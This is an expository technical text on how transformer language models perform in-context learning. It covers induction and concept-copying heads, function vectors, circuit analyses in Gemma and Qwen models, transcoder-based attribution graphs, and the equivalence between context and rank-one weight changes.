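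Pretrained models contain heads that attend to several successors at once. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave three Qwen2.5 models sequences built from chunks such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", with random tokens in place of the letters, so that either "a" or "b" may follow "c", depending on the chunk. Induction heads in early layers attended to successors regardless of the chunk, while some in later layers learned, over the course of the sequence, to attend to successors from the right kind of chunk. Removing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) to chance performance, while removing the same number of other heads did little harm.

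In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Saanum and colleagues also removed one previous-token head. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it almost completely lost its ability to select the successors from the right chunk. This result resembles the partial and exact matches that D'Angelo and colleagues describe, though their theory covers only two-layer networks and artificial chains.

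How much counting helps a model predict a text depends on the text's repetitions. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that whether induction heads form depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens recur in the training data and how reliably the same token follows.

Counting exact tokens doesn't explain everything these heads do. Saanum and colleagues also tested a prompt that mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then says that seeing the Alamo made the writer realise how much they liked "San". "Antonio" and "Francisco" had each followed "San" exactly once, and an early induction head attended to them about equally, as expected from a frequency count. A later one attended more to "Antonio", although the words just before the final "San" matched neither earlier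 mention. To choose between the two names, the model had to use the connection between the Alamo and San Antonio.

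## How heads carry meanings and tasks across examples

Unlike in the San Antonio prompt, the right answer often hasn't appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a prompt lists "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo" on separate lines and ends with "Kenya:". The next word should be "Nairobi", which isn't in the prompt. The colon has occurred twice before, so an induction head that matches exact tokens would promote "Paris" and "Tokyo", which are capitals but not Kenya's. To predict "Nairobi", a model has to combine what it learned about Kenya in training with a relation that only the earlier examples show. Translating a new word poses the same problem.

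### Induction heads that also match meanings

Olsson and colleagues searched their 13-billion-parameter model for heads that match repeated random tokens and also do something more abstract. The head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 and a copying score of only 0.20 was one of them. Given the same text in English, French and German, it attended from each word to the earlier word whose meaning should come next. The attended position didn't advance steadily by one token at a time, because languages differ in word order and in tokens per word.

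Another head scored 0.94 on prefix matching and 0.69 on copying. Olsson and colleagues tested it on made-up lines that each followed one of four templates and ended with a colon and that template's number. At the colon after "January bird", the head attended mainly to the line "April fish", which also has a month and an animal. It put little attention on "grey bird", even though that line also contains "bird". On a range of similar problems, about 65 percent of its attention went to correct positions. If the templates were equally common, spreading attention evenly over the earlier lines would put only about a quarter there.

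The same circuit could match both exact repeats and words with related meanings. If the vectors that an induction head compares encode particular tokens, the head can find exact repeats. If they also encode that a word is a month, or that it means "dog", the head can find other words that share that property. Olsson and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis, since they couldn't reverse-engineer heads in models with MLP layers. Their evidence for these two heads is attention patterns and effects on the logits, which doesn't establish that the model needs the heads for translation or template matching.

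### Copying a word instead of a token

The word "waxwing" splits into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies one token at a time promotes "w" first and can't promote "ax" until the model has reached "w". A head that copies the whole word could supply information about "ax" one step earlier.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, used this difference to search four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained some random tokens followed by a name or other multi-token expression, then a line break, the same random tokens again and the first token of the expression. They recorded each head's output at the last random token, one position before the end, and patched it into a prompt with a different first half. The head's concept copying score is the average rise in the probability of the expression's second token, $c_2$:

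$$S_{\text{concept}}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p(c_2 \mid \text{head } a \text{ patched}) - p(c_2 \mid \text{no patch})\,\right]$$

For the token copying score, they used random tokens instead of a real expression and measured how much the probability of the next token rose.

The two rankings had few heads in common, and the scores were not correlated, though some heads did a bit of both token and concept copying. The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. When "windowpane" was the next word, token copying heads in Llama 2 7B attended to its first token, "window", while concept copying heads attended to its last, "ane". Earlier work had found that models tend to store information about a whole word at its final token.

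Feucht and colleagues then ablated the top heads from each ranking and gave the models lists of ten words to copy or transform. In Llama 2 7B, removing concept heads made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying nonsense. Removing token heads did the reverse. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, presumably because either type of head is enough for that task. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, so token heads may help with meaning for those words.

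With 32 token heads removed, Llama 2 7B began to paraphrase sentences it should have repeated exactly. In one sentence, it changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and moved a later phrase.

The meanings that concept heads carry seem to be largely independent of language. Feucht and colleagues had Llama 2 7B translate a word such as "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched the outputs of its 80 top concept heads into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". The patch changed the meaning but not the output language, so other components must specify the language.

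### Function vectors

Function-vector heads encode which task the examples demonstrate. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found them by corrupting the examples and checking which heads could restore the correct answer. For the task of giving a word's opposite, for example, they ran a model on many prompts with correct examples, such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", and averaged each head's output at the last token. The average keeps what the prompts share and loses most of what is specific to their words.

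They then shuffled the answers, giving "hot: short" and "tall: cold", which lowered the probability of the right answer to a new query. Into this spoiled prompt they inserted one head's average output from the correct prompts. The head's function-vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer, averaged over tasks and prompts:

$$S_{\text{FV}}(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p(y \mid \tilde{x},\; a := \bar{a}_t) - p(y \mid \tilde{x})\,\right]$$

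Here $\tilde{x}$ is a prompt for task $t$ with shuffled answers, $y$ is the right answer to its query, and $\bar{a}_t$ is the head's average output on correct prompts for that task. If inserting $\bar{a}_t$ raises the probability of "dry" as the opposite of "wet" from 0.10 to 0.14, that prompt contributes 0.04.

GPT-J has 448 attention heads. Todd and colleagues took the ten with the highest scores and added up their average outputs for a task. This sum is the task's function vector:

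$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \text{top heads}} \bar{a}_t$$

They added it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the network, and measured accuracy on six tasks:

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

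These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly after ten proper examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When a sentence introduced a word and stopped at "means", the antonym vector raised the rate at which GPT-J supplied the word's opposite from 1.5 to 55.2 percent.

Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect. If it only raised the logits of likely answers, it should still have worked there. So later components, including features in MLP layers, evidently have to apply the relation to the query.

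Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found something similar without singling out heads. They gave a model some examples and a dummy query, such as "Plum", followed by an arrow, and recorded the entire residual stream at that arrow in a middle layer. Then they ran the model on the real query with no examples and replaced the vector at its arrow with the recorded one. The recorded vector couldn't contain the answer, because the model had not seen the real query when it was recorded. Across 18 tasks, this method kept about 80 to 90 percent of ordinary few-shot accuracy, while the query alone reached 10 to 20 percent.

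The inserted vector could override examples in the prompt. When the examples called for the last item of a list and the vector came from prompts that called for the first, the model gave the first item 78 percent of the time. All of these tasks had single-token answers, and Hendel and colleagues did not explain how the model builds the vector.

Most function-vector heads are not induction heads, though the two are related. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the top 2 percent of heads by function-vector score with the top 2 percent by induction score in 12 models. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the others. But in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and removing them reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction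 heads did. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) trained a model without counting the loss on tokens that induction could predict. The model was much worse at copying, but it still developed function-vector and concept heads and learned tasks whose answers were not in the prompt.

Translation uses both a meaning and a task. When Feucht and colleagues patched function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model tended to translate the German word into English instead of Russian. Patching concept heads had changed the word but not the language. The division isn't complete, though, because one head in each Llama model had both the highest concept copying score and the highest function-vector score.

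### From ten examples to one answer

How does information from separate examples reach the last token? Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, traced its path in Gemma 2 2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. They used five tasks: copying a word, capitalizing it, putting a verb in the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. A prompt with $N$ examples has the form

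$$x_1\; t_1\; y_1\; n_1\; \dots\; x_N\; t_N\; y_N\; n_N\; x_{N+1}\; t_{N+1}$$

where $x_i$ is an input such as "France", $y_i$ is its output, $t_i$ is a tab and $n_i$ is a line break. The model starts its answer at the last tab, $t_{N+1}$.

Bakalova and colleagues treated each of these as a node in a graph, counting a word of several tokens as one node. An edge from one node to a later one represents everything that attention heads carry directly between them, in all layers. To ablate the edge from A to B, they replaced the keys and values that B reads from A with those from a prompt of random words. Other positions still read the original keys and values, so without the edge from "Paris" to the last tab, for example, information about "Paris" can still reach the tab through "Tokyo". The random prompt had the same separators and the same number of tokens in each word, so the ablation removed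 information about the words but not about the layout.

The simplest candidate was a parallel circuit, in which each example contributes independently. It has edges from each input to its own output, from every output to the last tab, and from the query to the last tab. Bakalova and colleagues ablated the other edges between positions in the prompt, then restored links between examples where the parallel circuit fell short. The accuracies with ten examples were:

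| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | Links between examples | Chosen circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.96 | None | 0.96 |
| Past tense | 0.99 | 0.93 | Each input to the next, each output to the next | 0.94 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.91 | 0.80 | Each input to the next, each output to the next | 0.87 |
| Capitalizing | 0.99 | 0.55 | Each output to all later outputs | 0.97 |
| Country's capital | 0.88 | 0.41 | Each input to the next, each output to the next | 0.80 |

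The parallel circuit kept at least 85 percent of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60 percent on capitalizing words and naming capitals. With the added links, the circuits kept at least 90 percent on all five tasks. The same was true when the researchers tested these circuits in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

The circuits did less well with five examples, a prompt length not used to choose them. The past-tense circuit reached an accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.93 for the full model, and the capital-city circuit reached 0.66, compared with 0.85. Both circuits reached only about 80 percent of the full model's accuracy. Each accuracy comes from just 100 test queries, so small differences mean little.

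To find the heads behind the edges, Bakalova and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much ablating each head or connection would change the loss. The links between examples were mostly in the lower half of the network, and those from outputs to the last tab were mostly in the middle and upper layers. So the model relates each example to earlier ones before it combines them. The top ten function-vector heads for each task mostly helped combine the examples. For the capital-cities task, all ten were in layers 12 to 17.

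The experiments used five short tasks with a fixed layout, which differ greatly from ordinary text. A novel, for example, has no tab to mark where an answer is due and doesn't repeat one relation ten times in a row. The same circuit might lower the loss late in a glossary or a table, but the experiments measured accuracy on artificial prompts and don't show how much the circuit contributes in other text.

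### What the links carry

Bakalova and colleagues next patched individual links with activations from more selectively altered prompts. Accuracy hardly changed when the last tab read from other correct pairs, such as "Malaysia" and "Kuala Lumpur", so the particular countries didn't matter. When it read from mismatched pairs, such as "Canada" and "Beijing", the model failed on four of the tasks, so these links carry the relation between input and output. The exception was naming an athlete's sport, where the model kept more than 90 percent of its accuracy. A list of athletes and sports apparently identifies that task even if every pairing is wrong, which may help explain why false labels sometimes do little harm in few-shot prompts.

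The links between examples carried more general information. Links between inputs carried the kind of input, and links between outputs carried the kind of output and sometimes the relation. This could help with a query such as "Georgia", which might be a country or a US state. After a list of countries, it is probably the country, so the answer should be "Tbilisi" rather than "Atlanta".

The query "Kenya" apparently doesn't draw attention to other African countries, although the analogy with induction heads suggests it might. Patching in queries or keys from other prompts for the same task changed the similarity between the query and the examples but left accuracy almost unchanged.

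Similarity does matter when the examples call for different answers. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied prompts that label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones. Only examples from the query's class have the right label. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads in the middle layers write each sentence's class into the residual stream at its label. About ninety heads in the upper layers then compare the query's class with these stored classes and copy the labels of the examples that match. Gao and Gao describe these upper-layer heads as, in effect, induction heads that match on a class.

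They confirmed this division of labour by patching. When they swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, the values at the label positions in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86 percent of the effect on the answer. When they instead replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, the correct label's log-probability advantage fell by 2.87 nats, and the keys in those layers accounted for 2.35 of those nats. In a list of capitals, by contrast, every example demonstrates the same relation, so the model can use any of them. This difference could explain why Bakalova and colleagues found no preference for similar examples.

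This circuit also needs labels to repeat. With one example per class, the model gave the right label about 20 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 80 percent with two and 96 percent with six. Heads in early layers detect that a label has occurred before. Their signal makes the upper heads attend less to the first token of the prompt, where their attention otherwise goes, and more to the labels.

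### Why later examples can contribute more

Causal masking lets information pass only from earlier examples to later ones. In the list of capitals, "Tokyo" can therefore receive information from "Paris", but not the reverse. The vector at the first output can reflect only one example, while the vector at the tenth can reflect all ten. A later example's vector can be more informative for this reason, even if its input-output pair is no more helpful than an earlier one.

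Bakalova and colleagues tested whether the model uses this extra information. In the capital-city circuit with ten examples, they changed the information the last tab received from each output to what it would have been if random words had replaced the earlier countries. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.65, but only to 0.77 when the replacements were other countries. So most of the benefit came from establishing that the inputs were countries.

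Earlier examples matter more when some are ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is "put", so a pair with this verb fits both the past-tense task and copying. When seven of the ten pairs were ambiguous in this way, the full model still answered 95 percent of queries correctly, but the parallel circuit answered only 56 percent correctly. Adding links between neighbouring inputs and between neighbouring outputs raised the circuit's accuracy to 68 percent. A larger set of links, including some through the separators, raised it to about 90 percent.

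The ambiguous pairs evidently change how the model represents the clear ones, rather than the reverse, and only ambiguous pairs that come before a clear pair can affect it. When the last tab read the clear pairs from a prompt that contained no ambiguous ones, accuracy fell to 0.46. When it read the ambiguous pairs from a prompt that contained no clear ones, accuracy stayed at 0.90.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured how much each example contributes to the function vector. They let the last position attend only to example $i$ and the query, and called the resulting function vector $v_i$. The vector for the whole prompt was close to a weighted sum of these, as *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had conjectured for task vectors:

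$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, v_i$$

The average cosine similarity between the sum and the true vector was at least 0.925, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Inserting the sum into prompts without examples also reproduced most of the true vector's effect.

Later examples had a second advantage, because the function-vector heads usually attended more to examples near the end of the prompt, even with all links between examples ablated. Restoring the links let later examples carry more information, but it also spread attention more evenly over the list. With ten examples, the average position of the heads' attention moved about half an example towards the start on nearly all ordinary tasks.

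With ambiguous verbs, the links instead shifted attention toward the clear examples. Wang and colleagues placed clear pairs at positions 3, 6 and 9 and ambiguous ones everywhere else. Without links between examples, the three clear pairs received 32 percent of the attention paid to examples, hardly more than an even share, but with the links they received 61 percent. Their positions were the same in both cases, so closeness to the end can't explain the increase.

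## What MLP layers add, and how features are traced through them

A function vector represents a task, such as naming a country's capital, but the model still has to apply that task to "Kenya". Attention heads can bring information about both the task and the country to the last position of the prompt. But once its attention weights are set, a head can only add up transformed copies of the vectors at the positions it attends to, while an MLP layer can respond to the combination of task and country.

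Suppose $x_1$ is 1 if the current position has received one piece of information and 0 if it hasn't, and $x_2$ is defined the same way for another piece. An MLP unit that computes $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ outputs 1 if both pieces are present and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ can do this. If the sum is 0 when neither piece or only one is present, both weights must be 0, so the sum is also 0 when both are present.

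The MLP layer adds the unit's output to the residual stream as a new feature (a property of the text that the model represents). The feature can change the logits directly, and attention heads in later layers can match on it.

Some features take more than one MLP layer to compute. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit that should respond exactly when two numbers add up to 5. Its input is the sum of one contribution from each number. If this input is positive for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be positive for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the researchers found intermediate features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Later features combined these with rough estimates of the sum to reach the answer.

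### Why MLP layers are harder to read from weights

Elhage and colleagues could read induction from the weights of their small model because it had no MLP layers. For a given attention pattern, the path from a token through two heads to the logits is a product of fixed matrices. This is no longer true when the path includes an MLP layer, because the text determines which of the layer's units are active.

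Individual units are also hard to interpret, since many respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has units and so must spread each concept over many units.

Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that researchers train to undo this mixing. They approximate an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

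$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, v_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $v_i$ is the direction representing feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how active the feature is. Nearly all the $f_i$ are zero for any one token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes.

An autoencoder describes what a vector contains, but not how an MLP layer computed it. A transcoder instead learns to predict the MLP layer's output from its input, using sparse features as the intermediate step. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

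$$f^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\, h^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, f^k$$

$\hat y^\ell$ is the estimate of the MLP output in layer $\ell$, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero.

The researchers then ran the model on a prompt and held its attention weights and normalisation factors at the values from that run. This makes the input to each feature $t$ a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, each equal to the source's activation times a fixed weight:

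$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s f_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, the active features, the most likely next tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder did not reproduce. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the prediction.

### An acronym traced through an 18-layer model

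Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer research model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The model completed the made-up acronym with "DAG", which is a single token for this model. Induction can't produce this answer, because "DAG" doesn't appear in the prompt.

In the attribution graph, attention heads carry information about "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the last position. MLP features there amplify it and promote tokens with the right letter in the right place. From layer 13 onwards, the graph contains features that promote tokens with "A" in the middle, tokens that begin with "DA", and "DAG" itself. Some of the information also goes from the heads to the logits without passing through another MLP layer.

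To test this account, the researchers reversed the sign of groups of features in the original model. Reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote tokens beginning with "DA", as the graph predicts. "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph treats as fixed.

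Several groups have since built their own versions of the method for open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, according to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen.

### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse features to study few-shot prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". Its main model is the first version of Gemma 2B, which has 18 layers. It starts with task vectors like those of Hendel and colleagues, averaged over many prompts for each task.

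An ordinary sparse autoencoder split these vectors into more than ten features, most of them irrelevant to the task. The researchers therefore adjusted the feature weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|$$

where $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is the model's loss on prompts without examples when the weighted features are added to its residual stream. The second term penalises the use of many features. This removed about 70 percent of the features without weakening the vector's effect.

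Some of the remaining features were task-execution features, which are active just before the model has to carry out a task. In few-shot prompts, about 90 percent of their activation was on the arrows. They are also active in ordinary prose. In "hot and cold", for example, the antonym feature is active on "and", before the opposite appears. Such a feature could lower the loss on ordinary prose as well as on lists of examples.

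Task-detection features are active on the word that completes a task, such as "cold" after "hot". About 97 percent of their activation was on the outputs of the examples. In the antonym circuit, an attention feature carries the signal from a detection feature in layer 11 to the later arrows, where MLP and residual-stream features in and around layer 12 represent the task to execute. For most tasks, removing the detection feature while holding attention weights fixed greatly reduced the activity of the matching execution feature. The effect was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for putting verbs into the "-ing" form.

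How much of the model's performance does such a circuit reproduce? Kharlapenko and colleagues measured this as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is performance with the circuit alone ($C$), with none of the candidate features ($\varnothing$) or with the full model ($M$). Circuits of 500 nodes reached an average of 0.6, so they left about 40 percent of the gap unexplained. The search also covered only layers 10 to 17, because the method's estimates were unreliable in earlier ones. Bakalova and colleagues, whose circuits keep the examples separate, point out that this one merges them and so can't show whether one example affects how the model represents another.

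### How much attribution graphs leave unexplained

To test their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the model's MLP layers with it. The resulting model's most likely token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, which the original had completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent, compared with 21.7 percent for the one trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

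In a graph for a single prompt, error nodes make up the difference, so the final prediction is exact but partly unexplained. One representative graph had a replacement score of 0.61, which means that 61 percent of the influence on the prediction could be traced back to the prompt through features, while the other 39 percent began at error nodes. Its completeness score, which gives credit for partly explained paths, was 0.80. Pruning a graph leaves more unexplained. For another acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

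Some prompts are much harder to trace. When a request for malware was disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

The scores may also overstate how well a graph explains the paths it does cover, because a transcoder can produce the right output through a different computation from the model's. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in both the original model and its simplified version, the effects one layer later were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers.

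None of these figures reflects the attribution graphs' failure to explain why attention heads attend where they do. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows information passing from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show why any head attended to that token, and attending to the right token is the essential step in induction.

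### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. They used sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at both positions as a sum of features. Substituting these sums into the attention score $h_t^\top W_{QK}\, h_s$ gives one term for each pair of features:

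$$h_t^\top W_{QK}\, h_s = \sum_i \sum_j f_i^{(t)} f_j^{(s)}\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

A large positive term means that feature $i$ at the current position and feature $j$ at the earlier one together increase the head's attention to the earlier position. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph, to identify which heads' scores to examine.

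For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" forward attended to it partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the keys that a selected 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads computed at "Sally". The model then stopped predicting "Sally" and instead predicted other names common for aunts.

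The heads that had marked "Sally" as following "Aunt" also matched on meaning. Their attention scores came mainly from a "first name" feature at "Sally" and a "title before a name" feature at "Aunt". An idealised previous-token head would instead attend one position back whatever the token. However, the analysis didn't include the effect of position, and the same heads may behave differently on other text.

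Exact and approximate matching can work together. When the researchers changed the name to "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended the prompt with "Aunt Mary", the feature for "Mary" matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles separately matched each other. Both matches raised the attention score, much as exact and partial matches both contribute in an induction head that estimates frequencies.

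The method explains scores before the softmax, so it doesn't fully explain why one position received more attention than another. Error nodes also remain a problem. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead divides the query-key space into a few interpretable parts and measures what each adds to the score. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B, it found parts that represent categories of meaning and others that represent which items in a text belong together.

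### Context as a change to the MLP weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes the relation between attention and MLP layers without identifying any features. Let $a$ be the attention output at the current position when the input is only the current token, and $a + d$ the output when the input also includes the context, so that $d$ is the change due to the context. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix of the MLP layer.

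Because $a^\top a = |a|^2$, multiplying the matrix $W d\, a^\top / |a|^2$ by $a$ gives exactly $Wd$. Therefore

$$W(a + d) = \left(W + \frac{W d\, a^\top}{|a|^2}\right) a$$

The left side is what the MLP layer computes with the context, and the right side is what it would compute without the context if its weights were slightly different. The rest of the MLP layer's computation is then the same too. The change in weights is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. It is also the smallest change that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries. The only condition is that $a$ isn't zero.

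For example, take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the context, $W(a+d) = (4, 6)$. To get the same result without it, note that $Wd = (2, 4)$ and $|a|^2 = 2$. The weight change is

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

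and the changed matrix gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP layer through the residual stream, so $d$ must be restored there too. If the MLP layer ends by adding a bias, adding $d$ to that bias is enough. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) proved the result for any token position and any layer of a transformer with standard layer normalisation, and tested it on small transformers trained for linear regression.

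### The extension to Gemma

Many current models have no biases in their MLP layers. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, found equivalent changes for Google's Gemma models. A Gemma MLP layer has two input matrices, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and multiplies its normalised output by a learned scale $m$, one number per dimension. Let $v$ and $v_C$ be the residual stream before the MLP layer without and with the context, and $z$ and $z_C$ the same vectors after normalisation. The changes are

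$$\Delta W_{\text{gate}} = \frac{W_{\text{gate}}(z_C - z)\, z^\top}{|z|^2}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{up}} = \frac{W_{\text{up}}(z_C - z)\, z^\top}{|z|^2}, \qquad \Delta m = \frac{v_C - v}{g}$$

where $g$ is the MLP output before scaling and the last division is entry by entry. The matrix changes make the MLP layer compute what it would have computed with the context, and the change to $m$ restores the difference in the residual stream. Applying this to each layer in turn reproduces the output of the whole network, provided that no entry of $g$ is zero.

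Goldwaser and colleagues tested this on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They prompted it for a one-sentence Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot, then removed the prompt and recalculated the weight changes for every token of the answer. With 32-bit numbers, the changed model produced the same tokens as the original model did with the prompt. With the less precise bfloat16 format, only 87.5 percent of tokens matched, because computing $\Delta m$ can involve dividing by very small numbers. A more stable version of the formula raised this to 100 percent. The method also worked on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with an image in the context, and on a Falcon model with text.

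These tests confirm the algebra in real networks, but they don't reveal a shortcut the model might be using. To calculate the changes, the researchers first had to run the original model on the full context and record every layer's output.

### Why the identity does not explain falling loss

The derivation does not assume that the context is helpful, so a misleading context is also equivalent to a weight change. In the numerical example, reversing the sign of $d$ changes the output to $(0, -2)$, and the same formula gives a weight change that reproduces it. Dherin and colleagues note that the result holds even for an untrained network with random weights, which has not learned to use context.

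The change also differs from token to token. Suppose that at another position $a = (2, 0)$ and $d = (1, 1)$. The correct output there is $W(3, 1) = (4, 2)$, but the weight change calculated above gives $(4, 4)$. So the context doesn't turn the model into a single new model that can then process the rest of the text.

The identity is another description of a computation that attention has already made possible. Explaining why loss falls at later tokens requires explaining why $d$ tends to improve predictions, and why it improves them more as the context grows. That depends on what the heads have learned to match and copy, and on how the MLP layers use the heads' output. Goldwaser and colleagues likewise say that their result doesn't imply that a transformer carries out this learning procedure when it runs.

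### The resemblance to gradient descent

Dherin and colleagues go further and argue that the weight changes resemble learning. Let $a_i$ be the attention output after $i$ tokens of context, so $a_0$ is the output without any. Each new token then changes the equivalent weights by

$$W_{i+1} - W_i = \frac{W_0\,(a_{i+1} - a_i)\, a_0^\top}{|a_0|^2}$$

This has the form of gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, with a learning rate of $1/|a_0|^2$ and a different loss function at each step. Dherin and colleagues concede that the form alone means little, because any sequence of additive changes can be written this way. The loss function at each step is chosen to produce the required change.

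They offer stronger evidence from linear regression, where the context consists of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and the model has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. If attention has no softmax and its weights take certain hand-picked values, the prediction becomes

$$\hat y = \Big(\omega_0 - \eta \sum_i (\omega_0 x_i - y_i)\, x_i^\top\Big)\, x$$

This is the prediction a linear model makes after one step of gradient descent on its squared errors, starting from coefficients $\omega_0$ with learning rate $\eta$. The result proves that attention can compute this prediction, but not that a language model learns weights that do so.

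The researchers also trained an ordinary transformer on regression problems and compared its implicit weight changes with those from fine-tuning its MLP weights on the same examples. Test loss fell similarly in both cases, and the two sets of changes pointed in closely matching directions. The implicit changes became smaller with each further example, which alone is weak evidence of learning, since one more example has less effect on an average over many.

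In another experiment, they fitted one fixed weight change to up to 100 queries that shared a context. When fitted to enough queries, this change also worked well for new ones. Regression suits this approach because the same coefficients apply to every query. In the vet passage, by contrast, the model needs the surname after "Dr Ismene" but quite different information from the same context a few words later.

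## How these circuits form during training

A transformer starts training with random weights, so it has none of these circuits. The induction circuit usually forms within a short stretch of training, which lets researchers compare the same model before and after. They can also change when the circuit forms, or build one into an untrained model, and measure the effect on the loss.

### An abrupt change early in training

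Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In those with at least two layers, the token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. For the large models, this was only 1 or 2 percent of the way through training. Induction heads appeared in the same window. The training loss also showed a bump, briefly falling more steeply than before or after. The bump means that a great many predictions changed at once, because learning a single skill such as arithmetic would hardly change an average over so many tokens.

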